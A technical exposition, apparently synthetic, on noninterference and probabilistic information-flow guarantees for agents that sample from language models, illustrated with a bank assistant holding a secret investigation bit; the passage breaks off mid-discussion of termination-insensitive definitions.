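# Information-flow guarantees for systems that sample from a language model

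## What noninterference says, and what changes when a language model is sampled

Information-flow control is a branch of computer security that restricts where data may go after a program has read it. The more familiar access control restricts who may open a file, but not what they do with its contents. *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (Sabelfeld and Myers, 2003), a survey of the field, gives this gap as the reason for policies that cover a program from its inputs to its outputs. The standard policy of this kind is noninterference, which requires that changing the inputs an observer may not see does not change anything the observer does see.

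Researchers first defined noninterference for deterministic programs, which always return the same output for the same input. A system that calls a language model is usually not deterministic, because the model samples each piece of text from a distribution. Two replies to the same question can therefore differ even when no secret is involved. Stating a guarantee for such a system requires defining what it means for the output to stay unchanged when a secret changes, since the output varies anyway.

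The running example is a bank's assistant, which answers customers' messages. The assistant has access to one bit, *h*, which is 1 if the customer's account is under investigation and 0 otherwise. A customer asks why a transfer is late, and the assistant writes a public reply.

### Labels and flows

A label is a tag on a value that records how secret or how untrusted its sources are. Here *h* has the label "secret", and the reply has to be "public" because the customer reads it. Labels have an order, written ⊑ and read "may flow to". Public ⊑ secret holds, since copying public data into a secret file does no harm, but secret ⊑ public does not. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) present a small programming language for agents with machine-checked security proofs. Its labels are sets built from two tags, S for secret and U for untrusted. That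 gives four labels (the empty set, {U}, {S} and {U, S}), and one label may flow to another when it is a subset of it. A value with the empty label is public and trusted, and may go anywhere.

When a program combines two values, the result needs a label at least as restrictive as each of theirs. Systems usually choose the least restrictive such label, called the join and written ⊔. If labels are sets of tags, the join is their union. Chong's lecture slides, *Language-Based Security*, explain that with any higher label on *a* + *b*, the program might be unable to copy the sum to a place allowed to receive both *a* and *b*. Some systems put "trusted" at the top of the trust order. *SPA* (2026), which describes an information-flow system for agents, therefore takes the join of the secrecy parts and the meet (the greatest lower bound) of the trust parts, so one untrusted source still makes the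 result untrusted.

An explicit flow copies the secret directly:

```
reply = h
```

An implicit flow passes it through the program's choice of what to do next:

```
if h == 1: reply = "Your account is under review."
```

The second line assigns a public constant, so the leak comes from the condition. Suppose `reply` already held a default sentence. When *h* = 0, the program skips the assignment, so a monitor that checks assignments as they run has none to check. A customer who receives the default sentence can still infer that *h* = 0. Sabelfeld and Myers use a similar case to show why purely run-time monitors have trouble with implicit flows. The common remedy is a program-counter label, which records the secrecy of the conditions that led execution to the current line. A checker that analyzes the whole program before it runs can then reject any assignment to a public variable under a secret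 condition, in either branch.

Whether a program leaks also depends on what the observer can see. In the bank's case, the observer is the customer, who sees the text of the reply and perhaps also how long it took to arrive. Smith, in *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis*, gives a program that appears to do the same amount of work whatever the secret is. On a server with a 16K data cache, it took twice as long when the secret was 0, because only the other branch kept its data in the cache. This program would still satisfy a guarantee that covered only final values. Sabelfeld and Myers conclude that a system protects confidential data only with respect to a model of what attackers can observe, and Chong writes that model as a function from the history of a run to the part that the adversary sees. Definitions of noninterference usually also assume that the observer knows the code.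 The bank's customer would therefore know the assistant's instructions word for word and lack only *h*.

### Noninterference for deterministic systems

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, modelled a computer as a state machine with users. A command from a user may change the state, and an output function gives what each user sees in each state. Let *w* be a sequence of user–command pairs, and let out(*w*, *u*) be what user *u* sees after the machine has run *w* from its initial state. For a group of users *G*, let P(*w*) be the sequence that remains after deleting every pair whose user belongs to *G*. Then *G* does not interfere with a second group *G′* if

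out(*w*, *u*) = out(P(*w*), *u*)  for every sequence *w* and every user *u* in *G′*.

The people in *G′* see exactly what they would have seen if nobody in *G* had typed anything. Military-style multilevel security is a set of such statements: for any two levels *x* > *x′*, the users at *x* or above do not interfere with the users at *x′* or below. Goguen and Meseguer assume that the output function covers everything the system gives its users. They do not consider what users learn by other routes or can deduce by combining authorised facts.

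For programs with variables the usual formula is a different one. Smith takes it from earlier work by Volpano, Smith and Irvine, who borrowed the 1982 name because the two properties resemble each other. Let μ and ν be two memories, each giving a value to every variable, and write μ ≈ ν when they agree on all public variables. Write *c*(μ) for the final memory after program *c* has run on μ. Then *c* satisfies noninterference if

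μ ≈ ν implies *c*(μ) ≈ *c*(ν),  for all μ and ν on which *c* terminates.

This definition varies secret values, whereas the 1982 version deletes secret commands. Chong traces the idea of varying values to Cohen's "strong dependency" of 1976, under which an output depends on an input if two runs that differ only in that input can give different outputs. With more than two labels, the formula must hold for every label ℓ, and ≈ then means agreement on all variables whose label may flow to ℓ. Because of the condition on termination, the definition accepts a program that hangs exactly when *h* = 1.

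In the bank example, the formula compares two memories that differ only in *h*. A deterministic assistant satisfies noninterference if it gives the same reply in both cases, for every message the customer might send.

The same formula covers integrity, the protection of actions against bad data, if "untrusted" replaces "secret" and "trusted action" replaces "public output". Smith's order for this case puts untainted below tainted, so untainted data may flow into tainted variables but not the reverse. Suppose the bank's assistant also reads e-mails from strangers and can release a held payment. The integrity guarantee is that no change to the text of an e-mail changes whether the assistant releases the payment. Such a guarantee would rule out prompt injection, in which a model treats text it was only meant to read as an instruction. It would not make the assistant's decisions correct. Sabelfeld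 and Myers point out that a system can damage integrity without any outside influence, by computing wrongly.

### Why a single run settles nothing

Suppose an auditor has the record of one run, in which *h* was 1 and the reply was "Your transfer is being processed." The record could have come from a secure assistant that always gives this reply, or from one that replies "Your transfer has cleared" whenever *h* = 0 and so leaks the whole bit. The auditor can't tell which assistant produced the record, because the two behave differently only when *h* = 0, and the record doesn't include such a run.

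Clarkson and Schneider (2009) generalized this observation in *Hyperproperties*. A trace property is a set of runs, and a system satisfies it if every run of the system is in the set. For example, "the assistant never prints an account number" is a trace property, and a single run that prints one violates it. Secure information flow constrains how runs relate to each other, so it cannot be defined as a set of individually acceptable runs. Clarkson and Schneider express it as a hyperproperty, which is a set of trace properties.

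Running a deterministic program twice on the same customer message, once with each of the two values of *h*, shows whether noninterference holds for that message. If the replies differ, the program violates noninterference. If they match, proving noninterference for all messages still requires reasoning about the program itself.

### A model call as a distribution

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a conversation *c*, it assigns a probability P(*r* | *c*) to every possible reply string *r*, and a call to the model draws one reply from that distribution. Garby and colleagues represent the call as a function that takes a conversation and a reply and returns a probability, where the probabilities of all replies to a given conversation sum to at most 1. The conversation includes all prompts so far and the model's earlier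 replies.

The model builds the string one token at a time. P(*r* | *c*) is the product, over the tokens of *r*, of the probability of each token given *c* and the tokens already written. At every step the network computes a score *zᵢ* for each token *i* in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ* / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ* / *T*)

*T* is the temperature, a positive number that the operator sets. For a vocabulary of three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0, the formula gives:

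| Temperature | Score 2 | Score 1 | Score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *T* → 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| *T* = 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| *T* = 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| *T* = 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |
| *T* → ∞ | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

As *T* goes to 0, all the probability moves to the token with the highest score (tied tokens share it equally). As *T* goes to infinity, every token in the vocabulary becomes equally likely. In between, no token has probability zero, because an exponential is always positive. Two common settings change that:

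- Top-k sampling keeps the *k* most probable tokens, sets the rest to zero and rescales.
- Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total reaches *p*, sets the rest to zero and rescales.

The scores depend on the whole context. In a standard transformer, the network design behind most current language models, each position takes a weighted average of information from itself and earlier positions, and this repeats over many layers. The weights come from another softmax, so no earlier position gets a weight of exactly zero. Each new token then joins the context for the next one, so a small change in the first word of a reply can change the rest. *GIF* (2026), which proposes a way to track flows through a model, starts from the fact that any token may weakly affect any later token. The effect of a particular token may be too small to matter, but a reader can't point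 to a line in a trained network that doesn't use *h*, as they can in an ordinary program.

Sampling also breaks the test that compares pairs of runs. Suppose the bank's assistant gets the same message twice with *h* = 0 both times, and writes "Your transfer is being processed" once and "We are still working on your transfer" the other time. Read literally, the deterministic formula counts this as a violation even though the two starting memories are identical, so an assistant that never uses *h* would fail. Smith therefore restricts the definition to deterministic programs. Matching outputs don't show that *h* has no influence either, because the assistant may write the same sentence for *h* = 0 and *h* = 1 even if its probability is 90% in the first case and 60% in the second. Probabilistic noninterference instead requires the output distributions for the two values of *h* to be equal. Temperature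 changes both distributions, so it can change how much they differ.

### Whether the secret gets in, and how much comes out

Whether *h* can reach the prompt is now a separate question from how much the bank's reply reveals about *h* once *h* is there.

The first concerns the program around the model. If that program builds the prompt only from the customer's message and public records, the conversation *c* is the same for both values of *h*. It follows, without any analysis of the network, that at any given temperature the distribution P(*r* | *c*) is also the same for both values of *h*, provided that *h* has not influenced the model's weights or settings.

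A program can still leak a secret through the model when the secret's text is kept out of the prompt. Garby and colleagues give a program that first tells the model that *x* is false, then sends the message "Set x = true" only if a secret is true, and finally asks for the value of *x*. No message contains the secret, but the answer reveals it. This is an implicit flow in which the conversation acts as the variable. The bank's assistant would have the same fault if it fetched an extra page of guidance only for accounts under investigation. To prevent such leaks, Garby and colleagues label the conversation itself, and their interpreter stops the program when it tries to send "Set x = true" under a secret condition.

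Once *h* is in the prompt, labels give only a coarse answer. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes label propagation through language models as an open problem and holds that, for now, one can only assume that the output carries the union of the input labels. *SPA* applies a rule of this kind, giving the output of its quarantined model, which has no tools, the combined labels of its inputs and the control context. Under such a rule, the bank's reply becomes secret even if *h* did not affect it, and the customer cannot receive it unless someone declassifies it by explicitly relabelling it as public. Sabelfeld and Myers call the steady upward drift of labels "label creep" and judged that it made dynamic labelling too restrictive for general use. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* raises a similar concern about agents, which may need to release selected sensitive information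 to finish a legitimate task.

*GIF* argues that noninterference is too strong a target for agents built on language models, because an analysis that demands zero flow becomes either overly conservative or computationally intractable. Garby and colleagues nonetheless prove a form of noninterference for every program in their language. The two positions are compatible because the proof treats the model as a black box and gives all its output the label of the conversation. This lets the proof settle whether the secret can enter the conversation, but makes it conservative in the way *GIF* objects to.

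The amount a reply reveals about *h* can vary. If the model ignores *h*, the reply reveals nothing about it; if the model mentions a review exactly when *h* = 1, one reply gives the customer the whole bit. *GIF* proposes to measure the flow as the mutual information between a small disturbance to the model's numerical representation of the input and the resulting output. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. *GIF*'s measure describes the model's sensitivity around one particular input, whereas the bank needs to compare two whole prompts, one for each value of *h*, and determine what a customer can infer from the reply. If the bank can answer the customer without using *h*, it can keep *h* away from the model and need not measure anything. If the wording has to depend on *h*, the design requires some flow, and the bank has to decide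 how much to accept.

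## Choose what the guarantee says about randomness

Researchers have proposed several noninterference conditions for systems whose output varies from run to run, and some accept a system that others reject. Two versions of the assistant illustrate the differences. The blind assistant builds its prompt from the customer's message and public records, so *h* never reaches the model. The informed assistant has *h* in its prompt. When a customer asks "Is my account under investigation?", it answers truthfully with probability 0.99 and falsely with probability 0.01. Both assistants sample their replies at temperature 1. A useful condition should accept the blind assistant and reject the informed one.

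### Observational determinism

Observational determinism keeps the formula for deterministic programs and applies it to systems that can run in more than one way. Write *m* ⇓ *t* when a system that starts in state *m* can produce the sequence of events *t*. Zdancewic and Myers (2003), in *Observational Determinism for Concurrent Program Security*, credit the idea to McLean and Roscoe and give it as

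*m* ≈ *m′*, *m* ⇓ *t* and *m′* ⇓ *t′* together imply *t* ≈ *t′*.

Every possible run from *m* must look the same to the observer as every possible run from *m′*. Since *m* and *m′* may be the same state, a system passes only if the observer always sees the same output for the same public input. The blind assistant fails because its wording varies from run to run.

The condition restricts only what the observer sees. If the model writes an internal note for the bank's staff while ordinary code sends the customer one fixed sentence, the note can differ from run to run and the system still passes. The system also keeps passing when developers later settle choices that the design had left open, because this removes some of the possible runs and the remaining ones still look alike to the observer. Giffhorn and Snelting's *A New Algorithm for Low-Deterministic Security* uses observational determinism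 as a test for the weaker probabilistic condition described below. The test works because if only one public output is possible, its probability is 1 whatever the secret is.

*Safe Serializable Secure Scheduling* (2016), which deals with distributed transactions, relaxes the condition to allow certain kinds of nondeterminism. A similar change would help the bank. It can treat the random tape (the full list of random choices a run will use) as part of the starting state, and then compare two runs with the same tape. The blind assistant meets this version of the condition, since the same prompt and the same random numbers produce the same reply.

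Fixing the tape is still too strict for programs that use a coin toss to hide a secret. Suppose an assistant tosses a fair coin that nobody else sees, then prints "A" if the coin matches *h* and "B" if it does not. The customer sees each letter half the time for either value of *h*, and so learns nothing about *h*. But when the coin is held fixed, changing *h* changes the letter, so the fixed-tape condition rejects the program.

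### Possibilistic noninterference

Possibilistic noninterference compares which outputs can occur and ignores how often. If *m* ≈ *m′*, then every run from *m* must have a matching run from *m′*, and vice versa. In *Probabilistic Noninterference in a Concurrent Language*, Volpano and Smith state it as the requirement that the set of possible final values of the public variables does not depend on the initial values of the secret ones. For a system with only one run per starting state, possibilistic noninterference reduces to the deterministic formula.

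The blind and informed assistants both pass, as does every assistant that samples from the full softmax distribution, whatever its prompt contains. At a positive temperature, softmax gives every token a positive probability, so every finite reply has a positive probability too. The set of possible replies is therefore the same for *h* = 0 and *h* = 1. It contains all finite strings of tokens, up to the length limit if there is one.

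This condition is weak. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and its highest and lowest scores never differ by more than 30. At temperature 1, every token then has a probability of at least *e*⁻³⁰ / 100,000, or about 10⁻¹⁸, so any given 20-token reply has a probability of at least about 10⁻³⁶¹. Possibilistic noninterference does not distinguish a reply that unlikely from one with probability 0.99, because both are possible.

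*Information-Flow Security for Interactive Programs*, by O'Neill, Clarkson and Chong, gives the example of a program that reads a secret number and publishes whether it is even or odd, correctly with probability 0.99. If the analysis ignores the probabilities of the random choice, the program counts as secure.

Truncated sampling can make the condition fail, but the bank could not rely on this to detect leaks. If top-k sampling keeps the word "review" only when *h* = 1, the two sets of possible replies differ and the condition fails. But if it keeps the same tokens in both cases with very different probabilities, the condition holds even though the reply leaks information about *h*.

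The condition makes more sense when nobody can assign probabilities to the choices. Volpano and Smith used it in earlier work on multithreaded programs, where they assumed the scheduler picks the next thread unpredictably. They dropped that assumption because a real scheduler is more likely to be probabilistic. The objection is stronger for a language model, which explicitly computes the probabilities before each token is chosen.

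### Probabilistic noninterference

Probabilistic noninterference (PNI) requires inputs that look the same to the observer to give identical distributions over what the observer sees:

P(*o* | *m*) = P(*o* | *m′*),  for all *m* ≈ *m′* and every observable output *o*.

Some final states differ only in ways the observer cannot see, such as the contents of an internal log. Garby and colleagues therefore group the final states that look the same to the observer and compare the total probability of each group.

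The blind assistant satisfies PNI, since its prompt does not depend on *h*. The informed assistant violates it:

| Answer | *h* = 0 | *h* = 1 | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| "No" | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

The total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences, is 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table counts all the ways of saying yes as one output, and comparing exact wordings could only make the distance larger. A customer who initially saw a 50% chance of an investigation would be 99% sure after one answer.

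PNI does not forbid any particular sentence. Suppose the blind assistant, which has no information about investigations, tells 1% of customers that their account is under review. Some of those statements will be true by chance, but the customer learns nothing from them, since the assistant makes them just as often when *h* = 0. The condition works the same way for integrity. If the assistant releases a held payment in 2% of runs, PNI allows that rate but requires that no stranger's e-mail can raise or lower it.

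The guarantee has to cover the joint distribution of everything the observer sees. Smith's *A New Type System for Secure Information Flow* requires that changing secret variables leave the joint distribution of the final public values unchanged. Suppose the assistant has a formal and an informal greeting, and a formal and an informal closing line, and uses each half the time. If the greeting and closing line match in formality exactly when *h* = 1, the distribution of each line on its own doesn't depend on *h*, but a customer who reads both lines learns *h*. In a long conversation, the output *o* should therefore be the whole public transcript.

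PNI is a hyperproperty because it compares runs that start from different secrets. Wang, Nalluri and colleagues point out in *Statistical Model Checking for Hyperproperties* (2019) that the usual logics for probabilistic systems cannot express PNI, and they extend one of these logics so that a formula can compare probabilities across several runs. PNI implies possibilistic noninterference, since equal distributions give positive probability to the same outputs. The converse is false, because the informed assistant satisfies possibilistic noninterference but not PNI.

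### How a scheduler can leak a secret through frequencies

Gray first published on probabilistic interference in 1990. Gray (1992) gave a general model of probabilistic computer systems and two definitions of secure information flow. In *A Logical Approach to Multilevel Security of Probabilistic Systems*, Gray and Syverson built a logic for describing time, probability and knowledge in such systems.

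Volpano and Smith brought the idea to programs whose threads share a memory. They give an example in which every single run is unremarkable. Adapted to the bank, with `work` standing for any command that does not touch the reply, it reads:

```
Thread 1:  if h == 1: work; work
           reply = 1
Thread 2:  work
           reply = 0
```

At each step the scheduler picks which of the two threads runs next, each with probability 1/2. The thread that finishes last determines the reply. Either thread can finish last for either value of *h*, so the program satisfies possibilistic noninterference, and an auditor who looks at one run sees a reply that could have occurred with either value.

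The frequencies differ because *h* changes how long thread 1 takes. Let `work` be a single step. Thread 2 then needs two steps. Thread 1 also needs two when *h* = 0, one for the test and one for the assignment, so by symmetry the reply is 1 half the time. When *h* = 1, thread 1 needs four steps. It finishes first only if it wins at least four of the first five tosses, which has probability 6/32. In the other 26/32 of cases, or 13/16, it finishes last and the reply is 1. Longer work makes the leak worse:

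| Steps in `work` | Reply is 1 when *h* = 0 | Reply is 1 when *h* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 81% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 97.5% |

Volpano and Smith fix this with a command called `protect`, which makes the scheduler run the whole conditional as one uninterrupted step. For either value of *h*, thread 1 then needs two steps and the reply is 1 half the time. They prove PNI for programs that pass their type checks and protect every such conditional. The proof assumes that threads cannot read a real-time clock. The bank's customer is outside the system and can read one, so `protect` would not stop the customer from noticing that replies take longer when *h* = 1.

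A proof of this kind also depends on how the scheduler behaves, which language definitions usually leave open. *Probabilistic Noninterference for Multi-threaded Programs* (Sabelfeld and Sands, 2000) gives a definition that can hold for whichever scheduler the system uses. The definition uses probabilistic bisimulation, which matches the states of two runs so that matched states move to matched states with the same probability. In this line of work, the randomness came from the scheduler. In *Formalizing Probabilistic Noninterference* (2013), Popescu, Hölzl and Nipkow also let individual threads make random choices, and they checked their results in the proof assistant Isabelle. An agent that runs several model calls at once has both sources of randomness.

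### Computational noninterference

PNI requires exact equality, and a real sampler can break it even when an ideal one would not. Computers usually sample with a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long stream of numbers. A 128-bit seed has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so the assistant can produce at most that many different replies to a given prompt. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴⁰ strings of 200 tokens, so almost all strings with positive probability under softmax can never appear.

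The choice between assuming ideal random numbers and modeling a seeded generator matters when secret and public computations draw on the same stream. Suppose an internal fraud check uses ten random numbers when *h* = 1 and none when *h* = 0, and the model then samples the customer's reply with the numbers that follow. The prompt does not contain *h*. With ideal random numbers, the reply would have the same distribution in both cases, because any stretch of the stream is as random as any other. With a seeded generator, how the reply depends on the seed changes with whether sampling starts at the first number or the eleventh. An observer with unlimited computing time could try every seed with both starting points and see which combinations reproduce the reply. For a long reply, usually only the true starting point would fit, which reveals *h*.

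Computational PNI disregards this kind of leak and requires only that no efficient observer can tell the two distributions apart. An observer is an algorithm that reads the public output and answers 0 or 1. Its advantage is the gap between its probability of answering 1 when *h* = 1 and when *h* = 0. With unlimited computing time, the largest possible advantage equals the total variation distance. The computational definition considers only observers whose running time is at most polynomial in the seed length *n*. Their advantage must be negligible, which means that for every power *k* it eventually falls below 1/*nᵏ*.

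Backes and Pfitzmann, in *Computational Probabilistic Non-interference*, gave a general definition of this kind for reactive systems, which keep exchanging messages with their surroundings. They regard the computational case as essential for systems that use real cryptography, because noninterference there usually holds only while nobody has broken the cryptography. Sampling raises the same issue. If a proof assumes independent, uniform random numbers, a deployed system that uses a pseudorandom generator gets only the computational guarantee, and only if the generator is cryptographically strong.

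This weaker claim is unnecessary for a blind assistant that uses its random numbers in the same way for both values of *h*. The reply is the same function of the same seed in both cases, so the two distributions are exactly equal no matter how poor the generator is.

Computational PNI does not allow small leaks. The informed assistant still fails it, because an observer who reads the answer has an advantage of 0.98. An assistant that uses a certain sentence in 61% of runs when *h* = 1 and 60% when *h* = 0 also fails, because the gap of 0.01 does not shrink as the seed gets longer. A statement about growing *n* does not directly apply to a deployed generator with a fixed seed length, so the bank would have to specify figures such as the computing time it assumes an attacker has and the advantage it accepts.

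### Secrets that arrive during a conversation

So far *h* has had a fixed value before the run began. In a longer exchange, staff or internal tools may send the assistant secret messages while it is running, and what they send may depend on what the assistant has shown them. O'Neill and colleagues explain why it is then not enough to protect the secret inputs. Their example, which they take from Wittbold and Johnson, is a badly built one-time pad. In each round the program does the following:

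1. It picks a random bit *x* and shows it to the secret user.
2. It reads a bit *y* from the secret user.
3. It shows the public user *x* xor *y*, which is 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ.

The public user does not know *x*, so either value of *y* is consistent with what appears on the screen. But the secret user can still send any bit *z* by entering *y* = *z* xor *x*. The two copies of *x* cancel, and the public user receives *z*. A dishonest employee, or an internal tool that an attacker controls, could pass *h* to the customer this way while every individual input stayed secret.

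O'Neill and colleagues therefore protect the user's strategy, the function that determines the next input from everything the user has seen and entered so far. Their version of PNI, which builds on Gray and Syverson's, fixes the program, its starting state and the public user's strategy, and requires every sequence of public events to have the same probability under any two strategies on the secret side. The faulty pad fails because the public user always sees 0 when the secret user's strategy is "enter *x*" and always sees 1 when it is "enter the opposite of *x*". If the program instead picks *x* with a fair coin and doesn't show it to the secret user, the public user sees 0 and 1 with equal probability under every strategy, so the program passes.

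The definition does not protect values that are already in memory when the program starts. An assistant that held *h* in a variable and printed it would satisfy the definition. The bank can protect *h* by modelling it as the first message on the secret channel, as O'Neill and colleagues suggest for such values. Users in their model also cannot observe when events happen, so the guarantee does not cover the speed of a reply unless the bank adds time to the events.

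### Refinement attacks

Specifications often leave choices to the developer. For example, the bank's specification might allow the assistant to answer a question about a late transfer with either of two approved sentences, "We are processing your transfer" or "We will contact you soon". Either sentence is possible for both values of *h*, so the specification satisfies possibilistic noninterference. If the developer has the assistant choose by coin flip, *h* stays secret. But if a model with *h* in its prompt makes the choice, and picks the second sentence exactly when *h* = 1, the customer learns *h* even though every reply complies with the specification. Settling open choices is called refinement, and a leak that arises in this way is called a refinement attack.

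This can happen without any developer making a bad decision. Zdancewic and Myers describe a program that contains no secrets, in which two threads assign different constants to the same public variable. One of the assignments might share a line of the processor's cache with data that another program reads only if a secret condition holds. The secret can then affect which assignment happens last, and therefore the variable's final value.

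Observational determinism rules these attacks out, but it also rules out sampled replies. O'Neill and colleagues offer a condition called noninterference under refinement, which permits visible variation. They represent the open choices as lists of 0s and 1s that exist before the run begins. For every such list, changing the secret user's strategy must not change the possible public events. Public and secret choices need separate lists, because if they shared one, a secret branch that used an entry would change which entry decides the next public choice, much as the fraud check shifted the random numbers for the reply. For the same reason, they recommend separate pseudorandom streams for the two kinds of choice, which is an easy precaution for any system that samples.

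The lists have two limitations that matter for a language model. They cannot represent a choice that depends on the values of variables during the run, so the guarantee does not cover a program that lets *h* decide between the sentences. They also carry no probabilities, so the program that publishes a secret's parity with probability 0.99 satisfies the condition. An actual sampler would draw a number between 0 and 1 and answer "even" if the number fell below 0.99 for an even secret, or below 0.01 for an odd one. For 98% of draws, the two secrets would therefore produce different answers.

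PNI avoids both problems by requiring a stated probability for each choice. The bank then has to make sure that the deployed assistant uses those probabilities. The blind assistant satisfies PNI with any model and at any temperature. If an assistant receives *h* and its output distributions happen to be equal, changing the model, the prompt or the sampling setting can make them unequal.

*Compositional closure for Bayes Risk in probabilistic noninterference* (McIver, Meinicke and Morgan, 2010) defines an order for comparing an implementation with its specification. The implementation has to be at least as secure as the specification and remain so inside any larger program. For example, an implementation that reveals the last three bits of a secret number is acceptable if the specification already reveals the last four. This suits a bank that has decided to tell customers that a transfer is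 on hold but not why. The order covers random choices with known probabilities but not choices that the specification leaves entirely open, so the bank would first have to assign probabilities to the open choices.

### Choosing between the conditions

Which condition the bank can use depends largely on how the text shown to the customer is produced. If the customer sees only fixed sentences selected by ordinary code, observational determinism is achievable and continues to hold when the system is later changed. If a model writes the reply, PNI is the condition to aim for, stated over strategies when secret messages can arrive during the conversation. The computational version is the fallback when the argument depends on the quality of the random numbers. Possibilistic noninterference gives no protection when the model samples from the full softmax distribution.

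The table leaves aside timing and runs that never finish.

| Condition | Leaking system it accepts | Harmless system it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Observational determinism | None, for the outputs it covers | Any assistant that samples its public replies, even one that never receives *h* |
| Possibilistic noninterference | The informed assistant, and any other that samples from the full softmax distribution | An assistant that has one extra reply when *h* = 1, with a probability too small to matter |
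| Noninterference under refinement | A program that publishes the secret with probability 0.99, if the analysis ignores the probabilities | A program that hides *h* behind a fair coin nobody else sees |
| PNI over secret inputs | The faulty one-time pad, where a secret user chooses inputs after seeing *x* | An assistant whose distributions differ only in ways that no feasible computation can detect |
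| PNI over strategies | None, for the outputs it covers | The same as for PNI over secret inputs |
| Computational PNI over strategies | An assistant that reveals *h* only to an observer with unrealistic computing power | An assistant with a measurable difference so slight that the bank would tolerate it |

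## Account for runs that are blocked or never finish

An assistant fails PNI even if *h* changes only the chance that the customer gets a reply at all. This is a problem for agents that enforce a security policy while they run, because they stop a run when a check fails, and whether a check fails can depend on a secret. Termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference (TIPNI) weakens PNI to allow for such runs.

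### How a policy check can leak

In the earlier "Set x = true" example, Garby and colleagues' interpreter stops the run if the secret is true. If the secret is false, the run finishes and prints an answer, so anyone who sees an answer can infer that the secret is false. The interpreter's check keeps the secret out of the conversation, but the check itself leaks up to one bit.

To remove this difference, the interpreter would also have to stop the run in which the secret is false. That would require information about what the program would have done on the branch it did not take. A checker that reads the whole program before the run has this information. But part of an agent's program may not exist yet, because the model writes it during the run.

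Runs can also fail to finish when no policy check stops them. A program may crash, loop forever, or keep asking the model for code that never parses. Askarov, Hunt and colleagues (2008), in *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit*, mention two ways to guarantee that secrets don't affect whether a run finishes. One is to prove that the program always makes progress, which is difficult. The other is to forbid loops whose condition depends on a secret, which they call draconian. Tools such as Jif and FlowCaml, which check information flow in Java and Caml programs, allow secrets to leak this way instead. Hunt, Sands and Stucki (2022), in *Reconciling Shannon and Scott with a Lattice of Computable Information*, explain that an analysis that tolerates such leaks permits harmless loops that depend on secrets, but also permits a program that finishes only when the secret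 is zero or less.

### Subdistributions and compatibility

A subdistribution *p* gives each output *o* a probability *p*(*o*), and these probabilities sum to at most 1. The missing part,

*d*(*p*) = 1 − Σₒ *p*(*o*),

is the probability that the run never reaches a final state. Garby and colleagues compute *p*(*o*) by adding up the probabilities of all sequences of model replies that lead to *o*. A run that loops forever contributes nothing to any output, and neither does a run that stops at a failed check.

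Two subdistributions *p* and *q* are compatible if there is a third subdistribution *u* with

*p*(*o*) ≤ *u*(*o*) and *q*(*o*) ≤ *u*(*o*),  for every output *o*.

Informally, *p* and *q* would become equal if some of the unfinished runs finished with suitable outputs. We can also picture the system first drawing an output from *u* without using the secret, then sometimes withholding that output in a way that may depend on the secret.

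TIPNI replaces "equal" in the definition of PNI with "compatible":

P(· | *m*) and P(· | *m′*) are compatible,  for all *m* ≈ *m′*.

As before, *o* stands for a group of final states that look the same to the observer.

Checking the definition does not require a search for *u*. If a suitable *u* exists, then *u*(*o*) is at least as large as both *p*(*o*) and *q*(*o*), so

Σₒ max(*p*(*o*), *q*(*o*)) ≤ Σₒ *u*(*o*) ≤ 1.

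Conversely, if the sum on the left is at most 1, taking the larger of the two values at each output gives a subdistribution that can serve as *u*. Two subdistributions are therefore compatible exactly when their pointwise maximum sums to at most 1.

Suppose the bank's assistant picks one of two standard sentences by tossing a fair coin *x*, and the customer sees which one it picked. When *h* = 1, a fault keeps the assistant from ever finishing with sentence 1:

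```
x = fair coin, 0 or 1
if h == 1 and x == 1: loop forever
reply = x
```

The outcomes are:

| | Reply 0 | Reply 1 | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| *h* = 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| *h* = 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Larger value | 1/2 | 1/2 | |

The larger values for the two replies sum to 1, so the subdistributions are compatible. PNI rejects the program because reply 1 has probability 1/2 when *h* = 0 and 0 when *h* = 1. Alpízar (2011), in *Secure Information Flow via Stripping and Fast Simulation*, pictures such outcomes as buckets that share one gallon of water, with a separate bucket for runs that never finish. When *h* = 1, pouring the half gallon from the bucket for unfinished runs into the bucket for reply 1 gives the same amounts as when *h* = 0.

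### Why conditioning on finished runs is too strict

A more obvious way to ignore unfinished runs is to rescale the probabilities of the finished runs so that they sum to 1. The definition would then require these conditional distributions to be equal. Garby and colleagues report that they tried this definition first and found it to be wrong.

Equality after conditioning does imply compatibility. If *p* and *q* both rescale to the same distribution *u*, then *p* is *u* multiplied by the chance of finishing in the first case, and *q* is *u* multiplied by the chance in the second. Neither factor exceeds 1, so *u* is at least as large as both. (If one of the programs never finishes, its conditional distribution does not exist, but a subdistribution that is zero everywhere is compatible with any other.)

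The coin program shows that the converse fails, because its subdistributions are compatible but its conditional distributions differ. Given that the run finishes, the two replies have probabilities (1/2, 1/2) when *h* = 0 and (1, 0) when *h* = 1.

The deterministic condition compares only pairs of runs that both finish, so it accepts this program for either result of the coin. If the coin shows 0, both values of *h* give reply 0. If it shows 1, only the run with *h* = 0 finishes, so there are no two replies to compare. It would be odd for a probabilistic condition meant to extend the deterministic one to reject the program simply because the coin is random.

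Conditioning does detect a real leak, however, because a customer who receives reply 1 knows that *h* = 0. *The Complexity of Verifying Boolean Programs as Differentially Private* (2023) gives two small programs that make the difference clearer. It deals with differential privacy, which limits how much the probability of any output may change when a protected input changes.

- The first program always returns 0 on input 0. On input 1, it returns 0 with probability 0.01 and otherwise never finishes. It satisfies the termination-insensitive version of differential privacy with no permitted difference at all, because every finished run looks the same.
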